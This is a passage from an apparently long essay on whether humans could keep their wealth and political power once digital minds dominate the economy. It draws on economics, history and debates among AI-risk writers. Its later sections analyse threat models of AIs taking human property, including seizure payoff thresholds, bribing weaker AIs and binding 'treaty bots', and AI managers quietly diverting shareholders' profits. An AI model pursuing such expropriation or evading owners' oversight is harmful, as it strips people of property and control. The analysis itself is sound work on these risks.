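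For the human share to fall, the newcomers who make new fortunes must also be free digital minds. Trammell and Patel note that new fortunes now go partly to founders and early employees, which stops people who are already rich from owning everything. They expect founders and employees to stop gaining these fortunes when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Wealth would then become more concentrated, but humans would still own it.

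### What happened to British landowners

Millidge cites the landed aristocracies, which went from ruling their societies to being minor players at best within one or two centuries of industrialisation. In many countries this happened peacefully, even though landowners began with most of the capital and controlled the government.

Britain is a good test of his explanation because it had no revolution and did not confiscate the great estates. From the 1870s, cheap imports such as American wheat pushed down farm prices and rents. If owning an outdated kind of capital ruins an elite, British aristocrats should have fallen behind then.

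*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses probate records, which value what people own when they die, to follow Britain's hereditary peers. Their average wealth apparently did not fall during the farm depression, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's, and declined seriously only with the Second World War. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, date the start of the decline to the end of the First World War and find no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland.

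Peers' average wealth eventually fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, according to an article in The Conversation. But peers whose titles came from business lost wealth too. They had started out much richer than the old landed families, and the difference disappeared over time. Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class*, finds that the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent of people in England also fell, from 73 per cent in the 1890s to 20 per cent a century later.

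The timing suggests that politics did more damage than low returns on land. The top rate of tax on large estates rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent by 1920 and 65 per cent by 1941, and later peaked at 80 per cent. Heavy taxes also gave families a reason to hide wealth in trusts, and Cummins estimates that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32 per cent of the apparent decline among the richest Britons. The peers' probate figures also leave out land held in family settlements, so they are better evidence about personal fortunes than about the estates.

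I think this record weakens Millidge's explanation, but his prediction is still worth taking seriously. British peers had decades to move their money out of farmland, while humans might have only months or years. Peers could also let their rivals join them, whereas a wealthy AI could not become a biological human. Between the wars, new titles for rich businessmen hid a decline among the older families.

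From the 1980s, peers' estates recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to everyone else's wealth. The peers are a small-scale example of a group that is rich but holds a smaller share of wealth than it once did.

### Shares that outsiders cannot buy

Investors with equally good advice will not earn equal returns if some of them cannot buy what the adviser recommends. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Many firms grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them.

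They attribute the trend mainly to the growing importance of secret technology. Outsiders find it hard to value a firm that relies on secret technology, and the firm would risk losing its advantage if it explained the technology to them. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they pay more for the shares than small investors would.

Suppose that private firms make up 19 per cent of all capital and earn 71 per cent a year, while listed firms earn 45 per cent. Capital as a whole then earns about 50 per cent. Someone who can invest only in listed firms earns about five percentage points a year less than that, the same gap that erased a lead of 99 to 1 in 92 years.

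This gap now mainly separates rich humans from poor ones. The wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. As long as rich humans can buy into private firms, humans' total share of wealth can hold up even as most humans fall behind. That share would shrink if the fastest-growing firms belonged to digital minds that didn't need human money.

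Exclusion could then reinforce itself, because the smaller the human share of wealth became, the less reason AI-run firms would have to let humans buy in. Trammell and Patel note that firms accept the costs of a public listing because it gives them access to many more investors, and that a listing would no longer be worthwhile if a few people owned nearly everything. The same would be true if digital minds owned nearly everything.

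AI could also make it easier to value secretive firms and to combine small savings into large funds. If a year of first-rate investment research costs $10,000, it takes a tenth of a $100,000 portfolio but almost none of a billion-dollar fund. Ten thousand people with $100,000 each could pool their savings into such a fund and pay $1 each for the research. Trammell and Patel think such improvements might narrow the gap between rich and poor investors but would probably not close it.

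### What happens to shareholders after they buy

Investors can also lose money after they buy shares if the company's managers give themselves new ones. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares. If it sells 25 new shares at $1 each, it is worth $125 and each share is still worth $1, so the existing investors own a smaller part of the company but are no poorer. If the managers instead give themselves those 25 shares for free, the company is still worth $100, and each share is worth only 80 cents.

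This second kind of *dilution* can continue for years even if no one steals any of the firm's machines. If a firm earns 50 per cent a year and its managers give themselves new shares equal to 5 per cent of the existing total each year, outside shareholders earn about 43 per cent. Shareholders accept grants like this today when they expect good managers to earn them more than the grants cost, but they need some way to tell whether the managers do.

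Millidge thinks human shareholders would rarely be able to tell if managers were keeping a firm's profits for themselves. A person with a tiny stake in thousands of firms has little reason to study any one of them, while each firm's managers have a strong incentive to find ways to keep its profits. AI managers might also be smarter than their shareholders, work much faster and coordinate better with one another. He thinks humans could lose practical control of their companies long before they lost ownership.

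Shareholders could hire AI auditors that think as fast as the managers. The auditors would need access to the firm's records and the power to stop an abuse before it was complete. They would also need to stay loyal to the shareholders, even when the managers offered them more money.

Thinking slowly is a smaller problem for investors who buy and hold. Even in an economy that doubles every month, wealth grows by only about 0.1 per cent an hour, so a human who takes an hour to confirm a purchase misses very little growth. She could lose much more by trading with faster minds. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed has the equivalent of six weeks to study the news in that hour, and it will be most eager to sell her the assets it has learned to avoid. She could let an AI trade without asking her, but her wealth would then depend on how well she chose the AI.

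### The right amount of risk

Two groups with access to the same investments can still grow their wealth at different rates if they take different amounts of risk. The *Kelly rule* gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

Suppose a venture has an even chance each year of tripling the money put into it or losing all of it. Investors keep the rest of their wealth in cash, which earns nothing. Someone who puts a fraction f of her wealth into the venture multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f in a good year and by 1 − f in a bad one. Over many years she has about as many good years as bad, so her typical growth factor per year is the square root of (1 + 2f)(1 − f). It is highest when f is one quarter:

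| Part of wealth in the venture | Good year | Bad year | Average gain per year | Typical long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ×1.20 | ×0.90 | 5% | 3.9% |
| 25% | ×1.50 | ×0.75 | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| 50% | ×2.00 | ×0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | ×2.50 | ×0.25 | 37.5% | −21% |

An investor who stakes half her wealth each year doubles her total wealth in a good year and halves it in a bad one, so she typically ends up with about what she started with. The average gain across such investors is high only because a few of them have far more good years than bad.

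If digital minds stake a quarter of their wealth on this venture and humans stake a tenth, a human lead of 99 to 1 typically disappears in about 225 years. If humans stake half, the lead disappears in about 78 years. Trammell and Patel describe the general result that, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

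The rule matters most for risks that hit a whole group at once, such as a collapse in the value of computing hardware. If a million humans each stake half their wealth on a separate venture, about half of them win, and their combined wealth rises by 25 per cent that year. By pooling their money, they could each earn close to that average. Thousands of copies of one digital mind might find it harder to spread their risk this way if they all tended to choose the same venture.

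Retired humans who live on their capital might invest too cautiously, because they could not earn back their losses. Once they fell behind, they might take too much risk instead. Trammell and Patel advise readers who want to catch up with the very rich to take unusual risks, but warn that those who do will probably go bust. Taking such risks may be sensible for one ambitious person but is a poor policy for a group that wants to keep its share.

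A human investor who owns one millionth of everything keeps that share through booms and crashes without needing to know the Kelly rule, because her wealth rises and falls with the total.

### Two economies side by side

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a future in which humans and autonomous AI own separate stocks of machines and keep adding to them. They expect the human share of the economy to shrink gradually towards zero, even though the AI respects human property.

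They write total output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including robots and computers, H is human mental work and AI is the work of artificial minds. The function G combines the two kinds of mental work into a total, S. Machines and mental work complement each other.

A simple case of the paper's example formula shows what this does to returns. Yearly output is Y = 2KS / (K + S), where K is the number of machines and S is the amount of mental work. Each machine costs one unit of output and never wears out. With 100 machines and 100 units of mental work, one more machine adds about 0.5 to yearly output, a return of 50 per cent. With the same amount of mental work, the return falls to 22 per cent at 200 machines and to less than 2 per cent at 1,000.

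Humans who let only human minds run their machines would soon face these falling returns, because the number of human minds hardly grows. Digital minds could copy themselves as fast as they built machines and keep earning 50 per cent. The human share would then vanish, as Growiec and colleagues expect, even if humans saved as much as digital minds did.

But a human with a spare machine could rent it to the digital economy. The machine would be just as useful with a human owner, so in a competitive market she would earn the going return of 50 per cent. If minds multiplied faster than machines, machines would become scarcer and she would earn more, up to 200 per cent in this example. Humans could also keep some machines for their own economy and rent out the rest.

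Growiec and colleagues leave out the possibility that human investors could earn the same returns. They treat autonomous AI much like a foreign owner who takes income out of the country, and say they do not consider what domestic owners might earn on capital they invest abroad. They mainly aim to compare redistributive policies, and deliberately leave markets and preferences unspecified. Their production function therefore does not imply that the human share will vanish, though they consider that likely.

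Their analysis of full automation even gives human investors some hope. It implies that physical capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent and AI software's share approaches zero, because software is easy to copy and hardware is not. If humans began with nearly all the hardware and could lend it without restriction, they would receive nearly all the income. Millidge's leak would then be small, since a digital founder with a brilliant idea but no hardware would receive little. However, Growiec and colleagues think AI's share of income might rise sharply for a while before hardware becomes the bottleneck. Free digital minds that saved during that period could buy a large part of the hardware.

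Humans might also choose not to lend their machines. A government could forbid lending for fear of strengthening autonomous AI, and owners would hesitate if they doubted they could get their machines back. Human workers would also have reason to object, because every machine that leaves the human economy makes their labour less productive. Growiec and colleagues suggest that inequality among humans could stay fairly low in the separate human economy, where people still work. Lending would protect the human share of wealth, but most of the gains would go to people who owned machines.

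### Copying whatever works

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a broader form of equal returns. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with its own aims could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain about as much. The influence must be flexible, so that humans can decide later how to use it. "Stealing" means copying, so if the AI makes money by founding a chip company, humans can have a trustworthy AI found a similar company and send them the profits.

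If the assumption holds, the initial division of resources lasts. Suppose an AI with its own aims controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. Humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group can copy what the AI does. No group should then do worse than the AI, so humans should keep about 99 per cent.

One reader of Millidge's essay answered his historical comparison with similar reasoning, arguing that aristocrats would probably have kept their position if the share of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to making them richer had matched their share of the capital. Loyal AI could give humans that kind of help by finding new investments, negotiating with founders and watching managers for them.

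Christiano assumes the idea for the sake of argument and discusses many ways it could fail. The most basic is that nobody may know how to build AI that is both trustworthy and as capable as its rivals. If safety checks make human-controlled AI slower or more cautious, it earns less. Humans may also be too divided to carry out a plan that a single AI could follow.

Some people will care less about the distant future than an AI does. Christiano thinks this would give the AI a one-time advantage but leave the basic competition unchanged. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, replied that even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's potential value. Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed a good idea at the time. He considers that worse than dropping out of the competition, because it adds to the resources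 of the AIs that humans are competing with.

Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they would not have to understand it. A person could ask her AI to make money for her and keep her in control of the company and its profits, then leave the details to the AI. Dai objected that Christiano had elsewhere argued for the safety of AIs that follow much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without annoying anyone. A person may find it easy to trust an AI that does only what she can follow, but hard to compete using it. Christiano replied that he meant what people would want after careful reflection, and that their AI would draw on an even smarter AI's knowledge of which resources were worth having.

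His exceptions also include the cost of keeping biological people alive and safe. Digital minds can keep backups in several places and restore themselves after an attack, while humans need food, clean air and protection from disease. Growth would soon make a fixed safety cost trivial, but the cost might rise as potential attackers grew richer. If humans spent 1 per cent of their wealth on safety every year and digital minds did not, a human lead in wealth of 99 to 1 would disappear in about 460 years.

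## Whether digital minds would respect human property

The calculations so far assume that humans keep whatever they own. In Hanson's scenario, humans could hardly defend their property by force, because digital minds would vastly outnumber them and do nearly all the work. Their property would be safe only if digital minds had their own reasons not to take it.

### Why robbers might fear robbery

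In 1994, Hanson considered what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital. He compared this to children refusing to repay their student loans or fund Social Security, and to short people deciding one night to kill everyone tall. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members coordinated, but groups rarely do this. In the example, many short people have tall friends, and those who are blond know that blond people might be killed next.

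Hanson gave the same two reasons when he later compared humans to retirees. He argued that workers leave retirees' savings alone partly because seizing them would endanger the legal and financial system that everyone uses, and partly because workers have social ties to retirees. He admits in *The Age of Em* that workers expect to retire one day, whereas ems do not expect to become human. But ems would also retire. He told MIT IDE that an em can work usefully for perhaps a century of experience and must then retire to a slower speed. A retired em with savings would have reason to worry if other ems began robbing owners who no longer worked.

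In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has little to sell, so she should care much more about whether the locals obey a law that protects her savings than about what else they want.

Guive Assadi uses this reasoning in *The case for AI property rights* to argue that AIs should own property, because they would then depend on property being secure. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. His main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the Constitution, and they could easily win a war. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't take Alaskans' property is that other Americans would stop trusting that their own was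 safe.

AIs would not have to like humans to respect their property. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might get more of them by spending its wages on them than by joining a revolution it could lose. Assadi also doubts that humans have an instinct to respect property that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherer bands often force a successful hunter to share his kill, and some have murdered hunters who refused.

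Assadi discussed what his argument needs with the podcast host Daniel Filan in a February 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Combined with Hanson's version, the case for security has six premises:

1. There are many digital minds of varying ability, and none could take everything alone.
2. They own property under the same law as humans, which present law does not allow.
3. If they robbed humans, they would expect more robberies to follow.
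4. Nearly all of them could become victims, because better minds will one day replace them.
5. That danger would cost them more than human property is worth.
6. They have no special hatred of humans.

### Whether the robbery could stop at humans

Biological humans are much easier to single out than tall people. Height varies continuously, so a massacre of tall people has no natural stopping point. A digital mind could support a rule that takes property only from beings with human bodies, because it will never have such a body.

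Vladimir Slepnev's LessWrong post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* gives an economic reason why such a rule might hold. He expects keeping biological humans alive to become a less and less profitable use of resources, so the gain from displacing them would keep growing. AIs would gain much less by robbing one another, because they could get most of the benefit peacefully by sharing improvements, which humans cannot adopt. Slepnev concludes that AIs could take human resources by force without worrying that this would lead them to rob one another.

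The efficiency gain he describes exists only where humans use resources themselves, such as farmland or the site of a house. A human who leases computers to the highest bidder already puts them to their best use, so stealing them would transfer the rent to the thief without making the economy more productive. Slepnev also suggests that uploads might be much less efficient than optimised AIs, because they have too many neurons. Uploads who believed this would expect to be robbed after biological humans, which would make the two groups natural allies.

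Filan objects in the interview that if fear of setting a precedent restrained the strong, people who expect powerful AI would stop killing pigs, to set a good example for whatever may one day be stronger than people. Most of them still eat meat. Assadi answers that animals do not take part in any system of mutual rights. He also says that most people have never wondered what AIs might learn from their diet, whereas AIs will always know that better AIs are coming.

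He prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software but isn't robbed by Amazon. The comparison is a good answer to the worry that humans could not follow the most advanced forms of trade, since they would need only the simple ones. But the ice-cream seller is also protected by police and courts that Amazon does not run.

Assadi's evidence that seizures ruin economies comes mainly from War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. However, the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war and took factories and grain from people whose work they needed. Robots would keep working if their human shareholders were replaced.

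Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to the case of humans who live on their capital. The government made landlords sell at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. Other owners did not conclude that they would be next, and the economy grew very fast for the following two decades. A government can apparently take property from one clearly defined group of idle owners without destroying other owners' confidence, at least if people believe it will do so only once.

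### When a seizure would pay

How tempting a robbery is depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own H, digital minds own D, and seizing H destroys a fraction c of all wealth through fighting, strikes and abandoned investments. Digital minds end up with (1 − c)(H + D), so they gain as a group if

(1 − c)(H + D) > D

This is true whenever c is smaller than H / (H + D), the human share of wealth:

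| Human share of wealth | Digital wealth after a seizure that destroys nothing | A seizure pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times as large | 90% of all wealth |
| 50% | Twice as large | 50% |
| 10% | 11% larger | 10% |
| 1% | 1% larger | 1% |

The same threshold applies to a single digital mind that receives its proportional part of the spoils but then risks losing everything to a later robbery. It gains on average if that risk is smaller than the human share of wealth, though a cautious mind would require the risk to be lower still.

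By this measure, Alaska is an easy case for Assadi. Americans own well over $150 trillion, so Alaska's trillion is less than 1 per cent of the total, and seizing it would make other Americans richer only if the seizure destroyed less than that share of the country's wealth. Humans, by contrast, would begin with nearly all the wealth. If they owned 90 per cent of it, digital minds could destroy 80 per cent of all wealth in seizing the humans' share and still end up twice as rich.

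While humans do useful work, a seizure that kills or impoverishes them also destroys what they would have produced, which raises c. The danger is therefore greatest when humans have stopped working but still own most things. Bryan Caplan describes humans in this position in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, as outnumbered rentiers who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

A falling share would then make humans safer, because there would be less to steal. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if humans are not losing their wealth fast enough, AIs will at some point coordinate to take it while respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups that had a large part of the wealth but little power. Policies that preserve the human share could therefore make human property less secure.

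The danger would not necessarily pass as the human share fell. Digital minds would also be getting stronger and better organised, so the difficulty and risk of a seizure might fall even faster than the gain from it.

### Minds that expect never to become obsolete

Assadi explains why AIs would fear for themselves by imagining three kinds of AI, with A the weakest and C the strongest, in an economy where humans no longer work. If the others rob the humans, the A-type AIs see what happens to owners who have stopped being useful. They still have jobs, but newer models will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings, as the humans did.

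Filan asks what happens if the best possible AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent, and humans do none. The best AIs would know that nothing will ever replace them. Assadi replies that they would still need the weaker AIs, who might strike or demand higher wages if the best AIs robbed humans. Even a partly successful strike would be enough to deter the robbery if it cost the best AIs more than they gained from the humans.

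The best AIs might destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the hardware. Filan points out that being able to do this makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for Americans, who could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centre, because computers are much easier to ruin than land. He also expects simple, repetitive jobs to suit small, cheap models, so the conquerors would have to build replacements for the ones they destroyed. Filan doubts the threat would work if computers became valuable enough to protect properly, and the two leave that question open.

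The best AIs could also bribe the weaker AIs with a share of human wealth. Suppose humans own 50 units of wealth, the best AIs own 30 and the weaker AIs own 20. If the best AIs promise the weaker ones 20 of the humans' 50 units and keep the rest, both groups of AIs double their wealth. But the weaker AIs must then trust partners who have grown from 30 units to 60 and have just shown that they will rob others. Humans are safer if the weaker AIs cannot rely on the promise.

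That protection weakens as AIs get better at making binding promises. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He doubts they would completely solve the problem of trust, since one party could hide a back door in the design. Even so, a technology that helped AIs trust one another could make it easier for them to agree to rob humans, unless humans were also parties to the treaty.

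### One AI, or many that act as one

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI could run the whole economy by itself, because it would have nobody to frighten by seizing human property. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate, at 5 to 10 per cent. In the model behind this estimate, the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress explodes if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that the number has recently been above one. But he expects it to be lower during an explosion, because past research also benefited from growing supplies of chips and data, which would not keep up.

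He told AXRP that the risk of extinction or human slavery would be about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice that if they didn't. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that a single AI or a tightly coordinated group pulls far ahead. These are rough personal guesses, and they are little help in estimating the human share of wealth, since humans could lose half of what they own without being killed or enslaved.

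Ben Thompson of Stratechery finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and under property law as understood in 2025. He thinks AI that escapes human control is more realistic. If the world did move towards such abundance, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably. Mowshowitz agrees that it would be unwise to rely on current property rights lasting into an age of superintelligence, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

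Yudkowsky's comparison does not rebut Assadi's argument, because the sea has no property to protect from others. Thompson's doubt is harder to dismiss. Assadi gives good reasons for AIs to want secure property of some kind, but they could have it under new rules that recognise only AIs as owners. He replies largely that AIs would lose a lot by switching. Because AIs have very uneven abilities, he expects them to work alongside people for a long time and to build their own fortunes within human institutions before human labour becomes useless. At the turn of 2026, he could still point to AIs that solved olympiad mathematics but struggled to book flights. But the faster AIs overcome such weaknesses, the less time they will spend depending on human law.

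Assadi's historical evidence also fits gradual mixing better than sudden contact. British settlers destroyed Tasmanian society in the nineteenth century, after the island had been cut off from the rest of the world for some 10,000 years. The settlers had far better technology, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Elsewhere, conquerors often let the conquered keep some rank or property. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. One of his examples is less comforting than he suggests. According to the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty, some Mongols wanted to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded their ruler to tax its people instead. That bargain worked because the Chinese farmed and produced something to tax, whereas humans who had only their capital could offer nothing that their conquerors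 could not seize.

### Small risks over many generations

In his longer critique on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls Hanson's argument against a violent machine takeover much weaker than it looks. He thinks human-like ems would be dangerous because people have a long record of turning on groups they see as outsiders. He is not worried about AIs with robot-like minds, because he expects them to leave humans in charge of politics and business.

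Speed makes this worse. Ems live through years of experience in a single day, so Caplan argues that even a small risk of conflict per em generation becomes a very high risk per human generation. If the risk is 1 per cent in each generation, and each generation's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of at least one conflict in 100 generations is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

At a thousand times human speed, a 25-year generation takes about nine days, so 100 generations pass in two and a half years. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. That is 40 to 80 generations, which gives a roughly 33 to 55 per cent risk of conflict. Over 25 calendar years, or 1,000 generations, conflict would be almost certain.

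The 1 per cent is invented, and the result also depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is constant and independent. If nobody knows whether ems are peaceful, the risk might be 2 per cent in every generation or zero in every generation. The average is still 1 per cent, but a long peace would then be evidence that ems are the peaceful kind:

| Risk in each generation | Chance of conflict within 100 generations |
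|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% |
| Equally likely to be 2% throughout or zero throughout | 43% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of itself each generation | 18% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a fiftieth of itself each generation | 96% |

Caplan expects the risk to human property to rise over the generations, though it might fall if each peaceful generation strengthened the habit of respecting that property. He argues that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. Hanson saw the same danger in separation in 1994, when he wrote that violence is more common between groups that live apart and urged people to let uploads live, work, borrow and trade among them. But in his later scenario, the two groups separate for economic reasons, without any law banishing ems. Ems crowd into a few dense cities and think so fast that a human friend would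 take hours of em time to finish a sentence or two, so friendships between them could lapse.

It is also unclear whether the danger grows with the number of generations. If quarrels and ideologies cause wars, fast minds would go through more of these causes each year. Fast thinking adds less to the danger if wars start because armies have grown or food has run short, since those causes develop in calendar time. Some ems might live through hundreds of ordinary generations after retiring, and old minds who remembered being human could slow the drift.

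A conflict might also take only some of humans' property. If each conflict took a tenth of it, a 1 per cent risk of conflict in each of 100 generations would leave humans with about 90 per cent on average, though the first conflict might make others more likely. Filan applies similar arithmetic to a population of AIs. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a seizure of property, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one will, and the others then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

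### Losing property lawfully

Digital minds could also take human property without breaking any law. Suppose a woman's house stands on land that a data centre would rent for $50,000 a year, and the government taxes all land at 80 per cent of its rental value. A data centre could pay the $40,000 tax from what it earned on the site, but she earns nothing from it, so she must pay from other income or sell. If rents grow at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously, her annual bill after ten years is nearly $6 million. She can pay it if the rest of her wealth has grown as fast, but someone who owned little besides the house would have lost it long before.

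Such a tax formally treats everyone alike. So would a tax on each kilogram of carbon, although an adult human body contains more than ten kilograms and a computer may need very little. A uniform tax on land or matter falls hardest on whoever earns least from each unit of it, which would probably be humans.

Changes to procedure could have similar effects. If minds running 1,000 times as fast as humans set a 30-day deadline for contesting a claim and measured it in their own time, a human would have about 43 minutes. Humans could also lose property to fraud without any change in the law if the courts were too slow or too expensive for them to use.

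Fear of setting a precedent offers humans little protection against these methods, because digital minds already living under taxes and regulations would not take another tax or regulation as a sign that nobody's property was safe. Each change could also be too small to look like a revolution. If humans lost a tenth of their remaining property on each of 20 occasions, they would be left with 12 per cent of what they started with.

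Assadi allows for partial losses of this kind. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them. He also discusses Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing Native Americans to adopt modern farming and then give up most of their hunting land in return for tools and training. Assadi calls this policy economically rational, though he does not claim it was just. Calculating AIs with no hatred of humans might choose a similar one.

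### Enclosure and allotment

Slepnev supports his pessimism with two cases in which people who used land more productively displaced others by force. Farming societies displaced nomads, and English landowners enclosed common land. He concludes that property rights give way when the potential efficiency gain is large enough.

English villagers had long shared the use of open fields and commons. Each enclosure act ended these rights in a particular place and divided the land into private plots. Parliament passed over 4,000 such acts between 1750 and 1850, according to *The Second Displacement* by the land-rights campaign Universal Basic Land Access. The enclosure acts from 1604 to 1914 covered about 6.8 million acres in total, roughly a fifth of England.

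These acts were backed by force but followed a legal procedure. Supporters generally needed consent from the owners of most of the land by value, so a few large owners could outweigh a whole village. Commissioners then gave plots to those who could prove a legal right. Cottagers who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood by custom often got nothing, and some small owners sold their land because they could not afford their share of the fencing and legal costs. The great landowners used the procedure for generations without turning it on one another or coming to fear for their own estates, which is strong evidence that a propertied class can take from outsiders and keep its own property secure.

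Native Americans lost land in several lawful ways under the federal policy of allotment. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide reservations into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and open the "surplus" land to settlers. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. They lost 65 per cent in 47 years, an average of about 2.2 per cent a year.

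The government had declared roughly 60 million of the lost acres surplus. Most of the rest had belonged to individual Native owners. The government at first held their plots in trust, so the land could not be taxed or sold. Once it lifted those restrictions, many owners sold under pressure or to swindlers, and others lost their land because they could not pay the taxes. The courts did little to help, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override its treaties with tribes.

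Assadi argues that an earlier seizure, the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s, was a mistake even from the government's selfish point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. He does not discuss allotment, but by 1887 most armed resistance had ended, so the government risked much less by breaking promises. Supporters of allotment also said they wanted to bring Native Americans into the ordinary system of private property. Assadi relies on such a shared system to protect humans, yet many Native owners lost their land through it.

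But they had not entered that system as equals. The government controlled their property as a trustee, and many were not citizens until 1924. Biological humans would begin in a much stronger position, since they would own nearly everything and write the first laws. Whether they could keep writing the laws would depend on political power.

Retirees are safer than commoners or Native landowners were because it is hard to take from them without hurting other people. They vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker has retired relatives and hopes to retire. They also hold the same kinds of shares, bonds and bank accounts as workers. A commoner's grazing right and a tribe's treaty title were separate kinds of property, so lawmakers could weaken them without weakening landowners' or settlers' deeds.

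Protecting humans with special forms of ownership could make their property easier to target. A law that let only humans own land would help keep land in human hands, but digital minds could then tax or abolish landownership without risking their own property. Humans' shares in a fund that digital minds also owned would be harder to single out, unless the fund's register recorded which shareholders were biological.

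## Whether political power would follow wealth

Enclosure and allotment were lawful because the people who gained from them controlled the legislature. Humans with a shrinking share of wealth would be much safer if they still made the laws. Their chances of keeping that power depend on how closely political power follows wealth, and on what else has given ordinary people power until now.

### Wealth, control and political power

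A group can own assets without deciding what they do (control) or deciding which laws pass and whom the police and army obey (political power). Wealth, control and political power often go together, but there are many exceptions.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, each with the same claim on its profits. The founder holds 150 shares that carry ten votes each, and the public holds 850 that carry one vote each. The founder owns 15 per cent of the company but casts 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, or 64 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but controls it through shares like these. If every share held by a human carried ten votes and every share held by a digital mind carried one, humans could win shareholder votes as long as they owned more than one-eleventh of the shares. Those votes would matter only if courts made managers obey them, so control over assets depends partly on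 the state.

A group can also own a great deal and have almost no say in government. Around 1970, people of South Asian descent were about 1 per cent of Uganda's population and owned much of its commerce and industry, but few held political office and many were not citizens. In 1972 the dictator Idi Amin ordered most of them to leave within 90 days, and they lost nearly all the property they could not carry.

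Even formal political power can lose its practical effect. The British monarch is very rich and must still assent to every Act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Biological humans could similarly keep a constitutional right to veto laws but never use it.

### Why rulers shared power

The main reason to expect human power to decline is that rulers may soon no longer need people as workers, taxpayers, officials or soldiers. In March 1920, rebels led by Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin. Civil servants refused to carry out the rebels' orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within five days. Kapp would not have faced this resistance if he had been able to rely on obedient software and robot guards instead of people.

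The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as the solution to a problem of trust. Suppose a country produces 100 a year. A small elite receives 60 and everyone else 40. A revolution would permanently cut output to 70, all of which would go to the people. The elite could prevent it by paying the people another 30 a year. But the people can threaten revolution only in unusual years, such as after a lost war, and the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. If such a year comes once a decade, the payments average only 3 a year. The people would do better to revolt while they can, unless the elite gives them something harder to take back, namely the vote, which lets them keep taxing the elite in quiet years.

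As Trammell and Patel summarise the theory, industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise. In the example, full automation would raise the elite's share towards 100, so the people would have more to gain from a revolution. But they would have no work to withhold, and a robot army could defeat them. If the elite had nothing to fear, it would have no reason to offer the vote or respect it.

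Competition between countries may have mattered as much as fear of revolution. The computer scientist David Duvenaud argues in an interview with Wilbin that schooling ordinary people and giving them a say in government made a country stronger in war and richer than its rivals. Once machines do the fighting and producing, the same competition would favour countries that spend on machines.

People can be economically useful and still lack political power. Enslaved people did most of the work on Mississippi's cotton plantations and had no political rights. Migrants make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce and cannot vote there. Workers gain power when they can organise and their employers cannot easily replace them. An owner who can delete a striking digital mind and start another copy has little reason to bargain with it. If a few human owners controlled both the digital minds and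 the government, most other humans could therefore lose their political power without digital minds gaining any.

### The intelligence curse

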